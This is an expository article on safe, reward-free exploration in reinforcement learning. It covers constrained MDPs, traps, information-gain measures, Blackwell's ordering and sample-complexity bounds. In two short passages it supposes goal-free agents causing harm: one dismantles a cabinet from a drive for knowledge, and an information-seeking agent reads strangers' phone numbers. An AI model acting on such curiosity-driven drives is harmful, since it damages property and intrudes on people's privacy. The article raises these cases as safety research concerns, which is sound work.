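# Learning about the world safely before an AI's goals are fixed

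## The problem of exploring before the objective is known

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) improves by trial and error. Its designers define a reward, a number that scores how good an action or state is for the objective, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. To find out which actions and states earn reward, it has to explore, which sometimes means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Some of those actions may do damage, and researchers who study safe exploration try to limit that damage. The problem is harder when the agent has to start exploring before anyone has told it the objective.

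### A robot in an unfamiliar building

Suppose someone switches on a robot tonight in a building it has never entered. The robot has the night to look around, and tomorrow morning it will be given a job. Nobody has said what the job will be, though it might be delivering parcels or mopping floors. The building has five rooms. One contains a fragile cabinet. Another has a door that locks behind anyone who enters, and the robot has no key.

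Researchers usually model such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of landing in each possible next state. A state here could record which room the robot is in and whether the cabinet is still standing, which makes ten states. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the choice may be partly random. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) has the agent act in episodes of $H$ steps and scores a policy by its value, the expected sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode. Tomorrow's job will enter the model as a reward function, perhaps one point for each parcel delivered, but tonight that function is unknown.

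Damage gets a number of its own. The designers could subtract it from the reward, but then a big enough reward would pay for a broken cabinet. A constrained MDP instead has a separate cost and a safety limit $d$, the most cost that the agent may incur. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, write the aim as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le d,$$

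where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The separation keeps an agent from earning a high score through harmful behaviour, as Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, point out. For the robot it has another use. Its makers can write down the cost tonight, because a smashed cabinet is bad under nearly any job they might choose (clearing out the building would be an exception), while the reward has to wait.

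If breaking the cabinet has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the probability that the robot breaks the cabinet during the night. A limit of 0.01 then allows a 1% chance of breaking it. If each slow pass by the cabinet carries a 0.1% risk, the robot can make ten passes, for a total risk of 0.996%, but an eleventh would exceed the limit. A list of forbidden rooms could not express this limit. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) constructed a small example in which the same action in the same state belongs to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, because the danger depends on how often the agent visits that state, and they concluded that safety is a property of whole policies.

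A limit on expected cost still allows occasional bad steps. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, instead require every state the agent enters to satisfy the constraint, under every policy it uses during training as well as the final one. The policies used during training matter because a robot that becomes careful only afterward could already have broken the cabinet.

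The room beyond the locking door is a trap, a state from which the agent cannot return. The term also covers damage that nobody can undo, such as the broken cabinet. Much of the theory of exploration excludes traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel put this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The assumption fails on a ski slope that ends in a valley without a lift, which is why skiers avoid such slopes.

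Moldovan and Abbeel instead propose a criterion that fits the robot well. Someone may recall the agent at any moment, and an exploring policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy that then brings the agent home with probability at least $\delta$. One return policy has to cover all of the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the far room has a second way out, through either the left or the right passage, and the wrong passage is a dead end with another locking door. A way back exists in both possible buildings, but the robot has only an even chance of finding it because it does not know which building it is in.

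An agent that has a way back can still come to harm before it takes it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a test with a rover on a patch of ground beside a crater. A version of the method that didn't check for a way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. Another version checked for a way back but not for safety, and it treated all the ground, including the crater, as open to exploration. The full method checked both and covered over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

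### What the robot does not know

The robot lacks three kinds of information, and it could have one without the others: how the building works, what is dangerous, and what its goal is. It has no information about where each doorway leads, or that one of the doors locks. It might correctly predict that a bump will topple the cabinet, yet have no information that anyone minds.

Researchers have studied several of these combinations. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent knows which state each action leads to but must estimate both reward and safety from measurements. In *ActSafe* (2024), the agent knows the reward and the cost but must learn the dynamics. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019), it knows neither the transition model nor the safety function. The work of Yang, Simão and colleagues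 is the closest match to the robot's night, because their agent observes costs but no reward while it trains, and receives its task afterwards. Unlike the robot in the building, their agent trains first in a laboratory or a simulator, where it may do unsafe things. They assume that whatever matters for safety there works the same way in the real environment.

The robot's reward is unknown in a stronger sense than the reward in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. In that paper, the reward already exists, and the agent learns about it by visiting states. The robot's reward does not exist yet, so the robot can't learn it by exploring tonight.

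Ignorance of danger poses a different problem, because the obvious way to learn that an action is disastrous is to try it. Liaw and Plaut (2025) illustrate this in *Learning When Not to Learn* with the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action brings unlimited reward, another brings unlimited loss, and the agent can only guess which is which. Some prior knowledge is therefore necessary. Yang, Zheng and Li reach a similar conclusion about knowledge of how the world works, and call safe exploration almost impossible for an agent that starts with no model.

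The prior knowledge can be modest. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, it consists of a set of starting states that the designers know to be safe and a bound on how fast safety can change from one state to the next. If a robot measures, without error, a safety value 3 units above the threshold, and the value can fall by at most 1 unit per metre, then everything within 3 metres is safe, even where the robot has never been. The robot can move to the edge of that circle, measure again and extend it. The method works as long as the bound is right, which means assuming there are no sudden drops, such as stairwells.

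### Learning without earning

A learning agent usually has to split its time between exploring its options and using those it already knows to be rewarding. In the multi-armed bandit, the textbook case, the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. Its cumulative regret after $n$ rounds is the reward it has lost by not picking the best arm every time. In pure exploration, only the agent's final recommendation counts. It is measured by simple regret, which is the best arm's average reward minus that of the recommended arm.

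*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with medicine and cosmetics. In a trial for a severe disease, every wrong treatment harms a patient, so the losses during the trial matter. A cosmetics company tests face creams before sales begin, and it cares only about the cream it finally sells.

The two aims conflict. Bubeck and colleagues considered three or more arms with yes-or-no payoffs, and proved that if a method guarantees an expected cumulative regret of order $\varepsilon(n)$, then for some ordering of the arms its expected simple regret is at least

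$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the runner-up and $D$ is a constant. The best methods for earning have $\varepsilon(n)=\ln n$. That turns the bound into a multiple of $n^{-D}$, so the final error shrinks only polynomially, whereas an agent that simply tries all the arms equally often drives it down exponentially. The earning agent soon gives up on arms that look poor and returns to them only about $\ln n$ times, so a run of bad luck can hide the best arm for a long while. For small or moderate $n$ the methods built for earning can still come out ahead.

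Even the cream tester sees a result after every test and can drop a hopeless formula. The robot gets no such results. Jin and colleagues formalised its situation in two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs $K$ episodes and records the states and actions, with no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer interact with the environment. It receives a reward function, possibly one that an adversary designed, and has to compute a near-optimal policy from its records alone. An agent that must be ready for any reward has to explore every state it has a reasonable chance of reaching, so it needs more trials than an agent with one known reward.

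That protocol has no penalty for anything done while exploring, so the comparison with face cream stops helping with the robot, whose breakages matter even though its earnings tonight don't. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies a similar problem, a dosing trial in which the scientist wants only to learn which of several drugs works best. The scientist starts from safe low doses and must not exceed each drug's safe maximum, which is unknown. The paper's lower bound on the number of measurements includes the familiar term for telling the drugs apart and another for locating each safe maximum, so learning safely takes more data even when performance during the trial doesn't count.

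### Why the goal may come late

There are ordinary reasons to leave the goal open, though doing so can look like bad planning, and exploration as a separate step is already routine in homes. According to eufy's *Tips for the Omni C20 to Build a Map Quickly*, a product support page, the company's robot vacuum first drives around the home with its suction motor off. This takes about 20 minutes in a 1,000-square-foot house, and the owner has to open all the doors beforehand. In that case, though, the manufacturer already knows what the robot's job will be.

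One system often has to serve many tasks. Researchers therefore train behavioural foundation models on data without rewards, so that a single model can later produce a good policy for any reward without further learning. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, objects that the usual set-up gives the model a ready-made collection of states with their rewards. If the reward comes from a user's reactions, no such collection exists, and the agent has to act to find the reward. Exploration then resumes after the task has begun, so the two phases are no longer cleanly separated.

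In other projects, designers settle on the reward late because they write it by trial and error. They watch what the agent does, then revise the reward. If the first round of exploration had served only the first version, each revision would require new data. Jin and colleagues give this as a main reason for their framework.

Researchers have also tested a two-phase version of the problem with language-model agents, which act through text commands and software tools. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put several models into three text-based simulated worlds with no task and a limit of 100 steps, and counted how many of a fixed list of locations, objects and possible actions each one discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% on average and GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, while three small open models found between 22% and 31%. (Stronger models have since replaced the first two.)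 The researchers then gave each model's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and had it attempt tasks. Compared with having no notes, its success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.5's notes and fell by 2.2 points with notes from its own, poorer exploration.

Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks with reinforcement learning did not supply the missing skill, and its coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. One plausible explanation, from *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026), is that developers optimise agents to finish a given task in few steps, which gives the agents little reason to uncover anything else. Both findings favour a separate exploration phase, but they do not address whether it would be safe, and Ye and colleagues' coverage score does not penalise damage.

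Finally, people may not have settled what they want. In the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues sketched one way to build this uncertainty into an agent. The agent would hold a probability distribution over many reward functions instead of a single one, weighted so that a random change to the environment is more likely to be bad than good. They argue that people have already arranged their surroundings roughly to their liking. A robot with such a distribution would have a reason to leave a building as it found it, though its designers would still have to decide which changes count and what baseline to measure them against.

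### The warning of 2016

The same agenda lists safe exploration among five practical research problems. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues observe that a bad experiment in a video game loses the agent some points, while one in the real world may destroy the agent or leave it stuck. They point out that two common exploration methods ignore this danger. Epsilon-greedy exploration occasionally picks a random action, and R-max treats unexplored actions as if they gave the maximum reward.

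Amodei and colleagues add that more sophisticated methods, which follow a coherent exploration plan over many steps, could do greater harm, since a bad plan "may be more insidious than mere random actions". Suppose the locking door in the building lies at the end of ten junctions with two exits each. A robot that chooses at random takes all ten correct turns about once in a thousand attempts. A robot that plans routes to places it has not yet seen can get there on the first attempt, and it will try to once the room behind the door is the only one left unexplored. The persistence that makes its exploration efficient also leads it into the trap. Amodei and colleagues did not test this possibility experimentally, but the logic is hard to fault wherever the hazards are also the places that an agent knows least about.

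Designers of the time usually relied on hard-coded rules. For example, a robot helicopter might override its policy and gain altitude whenever it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid. They expect a little general knowledge to greatly help an agent avoid danger, since someone who knows very little about tigers can still tell that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. The researchers suggest several approaches, including practice in simulation, free exploration inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, and supervision by a trusted policy or by a person, though an agent may explore too much or too fast for a person to keep up.

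Some of these approaches have since produced results. Wendl and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already stays within the safety limit. Before each action, their agent adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of what the baseline would still incur if it took over after that action. If the sum reaches the limit, the baseline takes over. Under their assumptions, this keeps the agent within the limit in every episode with high probability, and they have tried it on physical hardware. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a filter that steers the agent away from failures and from regions where its learned model is uncertain. In two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a walking figure, they report a hundredfold reduction in failures compared with established methods.

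In both of these projects the agent had a task from the beginning. When the agent has no task yet, two questions arise. The first is whether it can learn its surroundings within a safety limit and still be ready for whatever task it is later given, and what its designers must know in advance for that to work. The second is whether the drive to learn is itself a hazard, even before anyone has given the agent a goal. Knowledge helps with almost any goal, so gathering it may be a convergent instrumental goal, one that agents with very different aims would all pursue. A robot with no task but a strong drive to reduce its uncertainty might take the cabinet apart to see what is inside.

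## Measuring what an experiment teaches when no goal is given

A robot with no task still has to decide where to look first, so it needs a way to score observations that doesn't depend on a reward. In statistics, Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a score for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, built simulated agents whose only objective is a closely related score.

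### Counting knowledge in bits

Lindley derived the measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which expresses uncertainty as entropy. If an experimenter gives probability $p(\theta)$ to each possible state of the world $\theta$, the entropy is $H(\theta)=-\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$ bits. Information gain is the amount by which an observation $x$ can be expected to lower it:

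$$I = H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(\theta\mid x)\big].$$

Suppose a prize is in one of eight boxes, all equally likely. The entropy is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Opening box 1 reveals the prize one time in eight, leaving no uncertainty. Otherwise seven boxes remain, and the entropy is about 2.81 bits. The expected remaining entropy is $\tfrac78\times 2.81\approx 2.46$ bits, so opening the box yields about 0.54 bits of information. A detector that tells boxes 1 to 4 from boxes 5 to 8 always leaves four candidates, or 2 bits, so it yields 1 bit. By this measure, which doesn't depend on what the prize is for, the detector is nearly twice as good.

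Statisticians who fit curves to data often use a related criterion, D-optimal design. After an experiment, the plausible values of the unknown quantities fill a region, typically an ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions. A D-optimal design makes the volume of that region as small as possible. The D stands for determinant, which is used to compute the volume. An engineer who has four measurements to find the height and slope of a straight line gets the smallest region by taking two at each end of the range. Spacing the four evenly makes the region about a third larger, and taking all four in the middle leaves the slope unknown. If the noise and the engineer's prior beliefs both follow bell curves, minimising the volume is the same as maximising Lindley's measure. The engineer's best design depends on the line being straight, because measurements at the two ends can't reveal a bend between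 them.

Several criteria of this kind are in use, and Ginebra (2007) notes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that there is no general agreement on what qualifies as a measure of information. The D-optimal criterion has reappeared in machine learning. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) simplified Lindley-style information gain until a deep neural network could use it, and arrived at a formula of the same form.

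### Agents that explore only to learn

Little and Sommer's agents live in a Markov decision process without the reward. Each agent can see which state it is in but has to estimate $\Theta_{a,s,s'}$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and its current estimate is $\hat\Theta$. Little and Sommer measure its ignorance as missing information,

$$I_M=\sum_{s,a} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\Theta_{a,s}\,\big\|\,\hat\Theta_{a,s}\big).$$

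The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average number of extra bits needed to record each outcome with a code designed for the estimated probabilities rather than the true ones. It is zero when the estimate is exact.

The agent cannot compute its own missing information, since that would require the true probabilities. It can compute how much an action should reduce it. This is the predicted information gain, or PIG:

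$$\mathrm{PIG}(a,s)=\sum_{s^*}\hat\Theta_{a,s,s^*}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\Theta^{\,a,s\to s^*}_{a,s}\,\big\|\,\hat\Theta_{a,s}\big).$$

For each state $s^*$ it might land in, the agent computes what its estimate would become after that observation. It measures each change from its current estimate in bits, then averages the changes, weighting each by how likely it currently thinks that outcome is. Psychologists had already used this average to describe how people test hypotheses. Little and Sommer proved that it equals the expected fall in missing information, provided the agent's prior beliefs match the process that generates its worlds.

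For example, if an agent tosses a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias equally likely, it predicts heads with probability 1/2. After one head, it predicts heads with probability 2/3. The PIG of the first toss is about 0.08 bits. After ten heads and ten tails, the PIG of one more toss is roughly 0.001 bits. Lindley's measure is higher for the first toss, at 0.28 bits, because it includes the whole change in belief about the bias, while PIG measures only the improvement in predicting the next toss. Both measures shrink towards zero with more tosses.

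An agent that always picks the action with the highest PIG may still explore badly, since the most instructive places can be many steps away. Little and Sommer therefore used value iteration, a standard planning method that works backwards from the future. Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, an earlier version of the study, write out the recursion. With the steps renumbered, it starts from $Q_0=\mathrm{PIG}$ and repeats

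$$Q_{k+1}(a,s)=\mathrm{PIG}(a,s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat\Theta_{a,s,s'}\max_{a'}Q_k(a',s').$$

After ten rounds the agent takes the action with the highest $Q_{10}$, observes the result, updates its estimate and plans again. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.95 in the 2013 study. The plan is only approximate because it relies on the agent's unfinished model and treats the PIG of each action as fixed, although every visit lowers it.

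The agents explored 200 randomly generated worlds of each of three classes:

- Dense Worlds have 10 states and 4 actions, and any action may lead to any state, with random probabilities.
- Mazes have 36 rooms and 4 unreliable movements. Thirty transporters in the walls all lead to the same room.
- 1-2-3 Worlds have 10 states and 3 actions. The first action always leads to one target state, the second to either of two with equal chance, and the third to any of three.

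The agents were compared with two controls. One acted at random. The other could jump to any state before each action, which gives an upper bound for agents that have to reach states through their own actions. In Dense Worlds, random action was already about as good as jumping, which left almost no room for improvement. In Mazes, choosing the action with the highest immediate PIG was no better than acting at random, and the planning agent learned much faster than either. In 1-2-3 Worlds, choosing the highest immediate PIG did beat random action, and planning brought a more moderate gain than in Mazes.

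The older exploration strategies did poorly. Always taking the least-tried action never significantly beat random action. Steering towards the least-visited states helped in Mazes, though far less than planning with PIG, and was worse than random in the other two classes. A method that rewarded past changes in the model was also generally worse than random. Two measures from psychology, combined with the same planner, came closest to PIG. One scores the expected change in the probability of the most likely outcome, and PIG beat it in all three classes. The other scores the expected total change in the probabilities, and PIG clearly beat it only in 1-2-3 Worlds.

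Little and Sommer then tested whether the knowledge was useful. They interrupted the agents at several points and had each one use its current model to solve two kinds of problem: reach a given state quickly, or collect as much reward as possible in 100 steps after learning the reward of every state. They compared each solution with the best possible one. Apart from the controls, only the agent that planned with PIG was always among the top performers on both kinds of problem and in all three classes. It also did better than BOSS, a reinforcement learner that had explored by navigating to targets it set itself.

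This is good evidence that an agent can prepare for a task without knowing what it will be. However, the tasks suited the measure, because missing information counts every state and action equally, and Little and Sommer spread targets and rewards over the states without favouring any. A task that depended on one corner of the maze would have been a harder test. They also gave the agents correct priors and small worlds, and the computation for PIG can grow with the square of the number of states.

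For the robot in the unfamiliar building, the larger gap is safety. No action in these worlds carries a penalty, and the 2011 version describes discarding any 1-2-3 World in which some state could not be reached from another. The agents therefore could not damage anything and, in the 1-2-3 Worlds, could not get trapped. Little and Sommer note that staying in a few familiar states may be valuable where few states permit survival, but they leave the question of how to balance caution and exploration to later work.

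### The screen of static

Surprise is easier to compute than information gain, and the two are easy to confuse. A fair coin is as unpredictable on its thousandth toss as on its first, with one bit of entropy each time, even though an observer has long since stopped learning anything about the coin. The third action in a 1-2-3 World is similar. Once an agent has seen all three target states, it knows from its prior that each has probability 1/3, so the action's predicted information gain (PIG) is zero. The action's outcome still has an entropy of 1.58 bits, the highest of any action, so an agent that sought surprise would keep choosing it indefinitely.

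Many curiosity methods reward an agent for its prediction errors, on the assumption that errors mark the places where it has most to learn. Imagine a screen with 200 pixels, each black or white at random in every frame. Every frame carries 200 bits of surprise, but an agent that has recognised the static as random gains no information from it. These methods would still reward the agent for watching, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to the first such methods in 1991. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that even an agent with a perfect model would receive an expected reward equal to the entropy of the transition, and so would seek out the most random transitions it could find.

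Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured how much random static harms the learning of an agent that seeks prediction error. They used a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half shows new static on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they tested how well each agent's model predicted the fixed pictures. The agent that sought prediction error had an average error of 7.11. It had learned essentially nothing, since guessing grey for every pixel gives 7.07. An agent that moved at random reached 2.35, helped by the grid having no walls. Bhaskara and Wang's own agent reached 1.86. It trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain however long the agent practises, and it is rewarded only for error above that level.

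Joseph and colleagues deal with static in another way. They train five networks to predict what comes next and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. On pure noise, all five networks converge on the same average prediction, so the reward disappears. The method also plans about 15 steps ahead and deducts whatever earlier steps would already have taught, so the agent gains nothing by planning to inspect the same uncertain junction repeatedly. In three grid-world tasks with a noisy screen, five of the six rival methods fell to near-zero success, and the new method beat the sixth on every task. Without the screen, a rival that seeks varied states succeeded about twice as often as the new method on one of the three tasks.

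None of this makes an agent selective about what it learns. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) says watching the noisy screen has no value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do at a given goal if it observes something before choosing. A screen that scrolled through strangers' telephone numbers would be just as worthless for most goals, but the numbers, unlike noise, can be learned. An agent that pursued information gain, such as the knowledge-seeking agents of later theory, could have good reason to stay and read them.

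### When the test with fewer bits is better

The eight-box example shows how much information gain and usefulness can differ. If someone has to answer one question about the prize, we can compare their chance of answering correctly after each test.

| Question | No test | Open box 1 | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prize in box 1? | 87.5% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Is it in boxes 1–4 or 5–8? | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
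| Which box is it in? | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |

For the first question, the detector is useless. Even when it points to boxes 1 to 4, the prize is three times as likely to be elsewhere as in box 1, so the best answer is still no. The test worth 0.54 bits settles the matter, and the test worth 1 bit changes nothing. The second question reverses the order, and for the third the tests are equally good. (No entry is below the one for no test, in keeping with Good's theorem, according to which free information cannot lower expected performance.)

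Sometimes one experiment is better than another whatever the question. A finer detector that identifies which pair of boxes holds the prize can replace the original detector, because its user can ignore the extra detail. The original can replace a faulty copy that gives the wrong half 10% of the time, because its user could reverse one answer in ten at random. Statisticians call the worse experiment a garbling, or degraded version, of the better one.

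Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses attainable with the second are attainable with the first. A garbling can never be more useful than the original experiment. The converse is also true but much harder to prove. If one experiment is at least as useful as another for every goal, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for a choice between two hypotheses and left the general case open. Others settled it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

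In modern notation, each experiment is a matrix that gives the probability of every result in every state of the world. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, state the theorem as follows. Experiment $\kappa_2$ is at least as good as $\kappa_1$ for every goal and every prior belief exactly when

$$\kappa_1=\lambda\,\kappa_2$$

for some matrix $\lambda$ of probabilities, which describes the added noise.

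Opening box 1 and using the detector fail this condition in both directions. Adding noise to the detector's result "boxes 1 to 4" cannot reveal whether the prize is in box 1, and finding box 1 empty does not reveal which half holds the prize. By Blackwell's theorem, each test is therefore better than the other for some goal, as the table shows. A ranking that holds for all goals must leave such pairs unranked.

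Information gain also ranks the experiments that Blackwell's comparison leaves unranked. When Blackwell's comparison does rank two experiments, information gain never contradicts it, because a garbled version of a signal cannot contain more bits than the original. For the remaining pairs, the ranking by information gain is wrong for some goals. The faulty detector yields 0.53 bits, almost the same as opening box 1. The sound detector is at least as good as the faulty one for every purpose, but opening box 1 is better than the sound detector for anyone whose question is about that box. Rauh and colleagues give another example, with two signals about three possible states. In one decision, using the signal that carries 0.66 bits earns an average of 3/8, while using the one that carries 0.31 bits earns 1/2. Much of the information in the first signal is about a state in which no action earns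 anything.

DeGroot argues in *Changes in Utility as Information* that the distinction between goal-free measures of information and those based on a decision-maker's goals is less sharp than it first seems. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to every box and receives a score equal to the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right one. The expected score is −3 without a test, −2.46 after opening box 1 and −2 after using the detector. These improvements equal the two information gains, so information gain is itself a value of information for someone whose goal is to forecast the complete state of the world under a logarithmic score.

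Other scores also reward honest forecasts, and they can rank the same experiments differently. Comparing experiments by which does better under all of these scores avoids having to choose one, but Pruss (2025) finds that this comparison amounts to Blackwell's, which leaves some pairs of experiments unranked.

### Inquiry with and without a purpose

Psychologists distinguish "interested" inquiry, which weighs the drawbacks of gathering information against its use for a task, from "disinterested" inquiry, which aims only to reduce uncertainty. Markant and Gureckis (2012), in *Does the utility of information influence sampling behavior?*, tested which kind people practise. Sixteen students played a game in which they uncovered squares of a grid to find a hidden letter and then painted in the rest. The penalty was one point for each uncovered square and two for each painting error. The researchers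 compared every choice with the square expected to give the most information and the square expected to save the most points. Information gain fitted the choices of all sixteen players better, even though the scoring rewarded saving points.

Markant and Gureckis suggest that seeking information gain may be a useful general habit because people can apply it even when the consequences of remaining ignorant are hard to predict. A robot that has not yet been given a job is in the same position. Their models considered only the next square, though, and the finding may not hold for other tasks. Lidayan and Acerbi (2025), in *Bayes-Adaptive Information Gathering*, designed a task in which some sources of information were more likely than others to lead to rewards. In their preliminary results, a model that estimates the usefulness of information predicted people's behaviour better than models of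 curiosity for its own sake.

There is a middle course between having a goal and ignoring goals altogether. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, give each item $k$ a need probability $p_k$, the chance that it will matter later. If someone has met the item $h_k$ times, their model puts the chance of knowing the right response at $1-e^{-h_k}$, and the value of one more look is proportional to

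$$p_k\,e^{-h_k}.$$

An item with a need probability of 0.5 that the person has encountered once scores 0.18, higher than a new item with a need probability of 0.1. Dubey and Griffiths tested the model on 298 people using trivia questions, varying which questions were likely to appear in a later quiz. They report that curiosity shifted as the model predicted.

The same weighting settles the dispute over the boxes. Suppose the question will be one of the first two in the table. Opening box 1 raises the chance of a correct answer by 12.5 percentage points for either question, while the detector adds nothing for the question about box 1 and 50 points for the other. Opening the box is therefore better only if the question about box 1 is more than 75% likely. The robot's designers could weight rooms and objects similarly if they had some idea of tomorrow's job. If they have none, they need the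 robot to collect data that will be useful for any reward.

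## Reward-free exploration and the price of not knowing the goal

Data that will serve any reward is a demanding target, and Jin and colleagues defined it exactly. In their two-phase protocol, let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions, and let $\hat\pi_r$ be the policy that the agent computes from its $K$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps once it receives a reward function $r$, which pays between 0 and 1 at each step. If $V^{\pi}(r)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under that reward, and $V^{\star}(r)$ is the highest value that any policy achieves, then exploration has succeeded when

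$$V^{\star}(r)-V^{\hat\pi_r}(r)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } r.$$

Exploration involves luck, so this only has to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. The sample complexity is the smallest $K$ for which it does. The total reward in a ten-step episode is at most 10, so $\varepsilon=0.1$ means losing no more than 1% of that maximum. "For every $r$" means that one set of records must work for all rewards at once, including a reward that happens to be especially sensitive to errors in those records.

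### Learning to reach every state

Since random wandering rarely reaches distant states, Jin and colleagues have the agent learn the way to each state on purpose, using artificial rewards:

1. Pick a state $s$ and a step $h$, and pay the agent 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 for anything else. A policy's expected reward is then its probability of being there at that moment. The agent practises for a fixed number of episodes with EULER, an existing learning algorithm, and keeps every policy it used.
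2. In each of those policies, replace the action at $s$ in step $h$ with a random one, so that the data will cover all the actions there.
3. Do the same for every other combination of state and step, and pool the policies.
4. Draw a policy at random from the pool, run it for one episode and record what happens. Repeat this many times.
5. Estimate the transitions by counting. If action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$ in 30 of 100 recorded attempts, the estimated probability is 0.3.
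6. When the real reward arrives, treat the estimates as the truth and compute the best policy for them with a standard method such as value iteration.

The robot in the unfamiliar building has ten states, so with ten-step episodes it would have to practise for a hundred different artificial rewards.

Some states are almost out of reach whatever the agent does, and no realistic amount of practice would produce good data about them. The algorithm can neglect any state that no policy reaches at a given step with probability of at least $\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$. There are $SH$ combinations of state and step, and an error at any of them can cost at most $H$, so neglecting even all of them would cost at most

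$$SH\times\frac{\varepsilon}{2SH^2}\times H=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

With 100 states, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the threshold is 1 in 200,000.

For the remaining states, Jin and colleagues prove that no policy takes any action in any state more than $2SAH$ times as often as the exploring agent does. With four actions, $2SAH$ is 8,000. If the best policy for a later reward takes some action in one of these states in a tenth of its episodes, the exploring agent takes it at least once in 80,000 episodes on average. With enough episodes, this coverage lets the agent estimate the value of every policy under every reward.

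### How many episodes it takes

Jin and colleagues proved that their algorithm needs at most about $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms and a term that matters less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. They also proved that no algorithm can succeed in every environment using fewer than about $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Both bounds quadruple when the permitted error $\varepsilon$ is halved.

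In *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020) lowered the upper bound to $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. Exploring agents commonly receive a bonus for trying an action, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ attempts. Ménard and colleagues use bonuses that shrink as $1/n$, so the incentive to repeat familiar actions fades sooner.

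The bounds still differed by a factor of $H$. The lower bound came from environments whose transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode, while the algorithm of Ménard and colleagues also handles probabilities that change from step to step. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, matched the upper bound and conjectured that it could not be improved. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved the conjecture by showing that any algorithm needs on the order of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, even if it is allowed to fail half the time. This matches the upper bound up to constants and logarithms.

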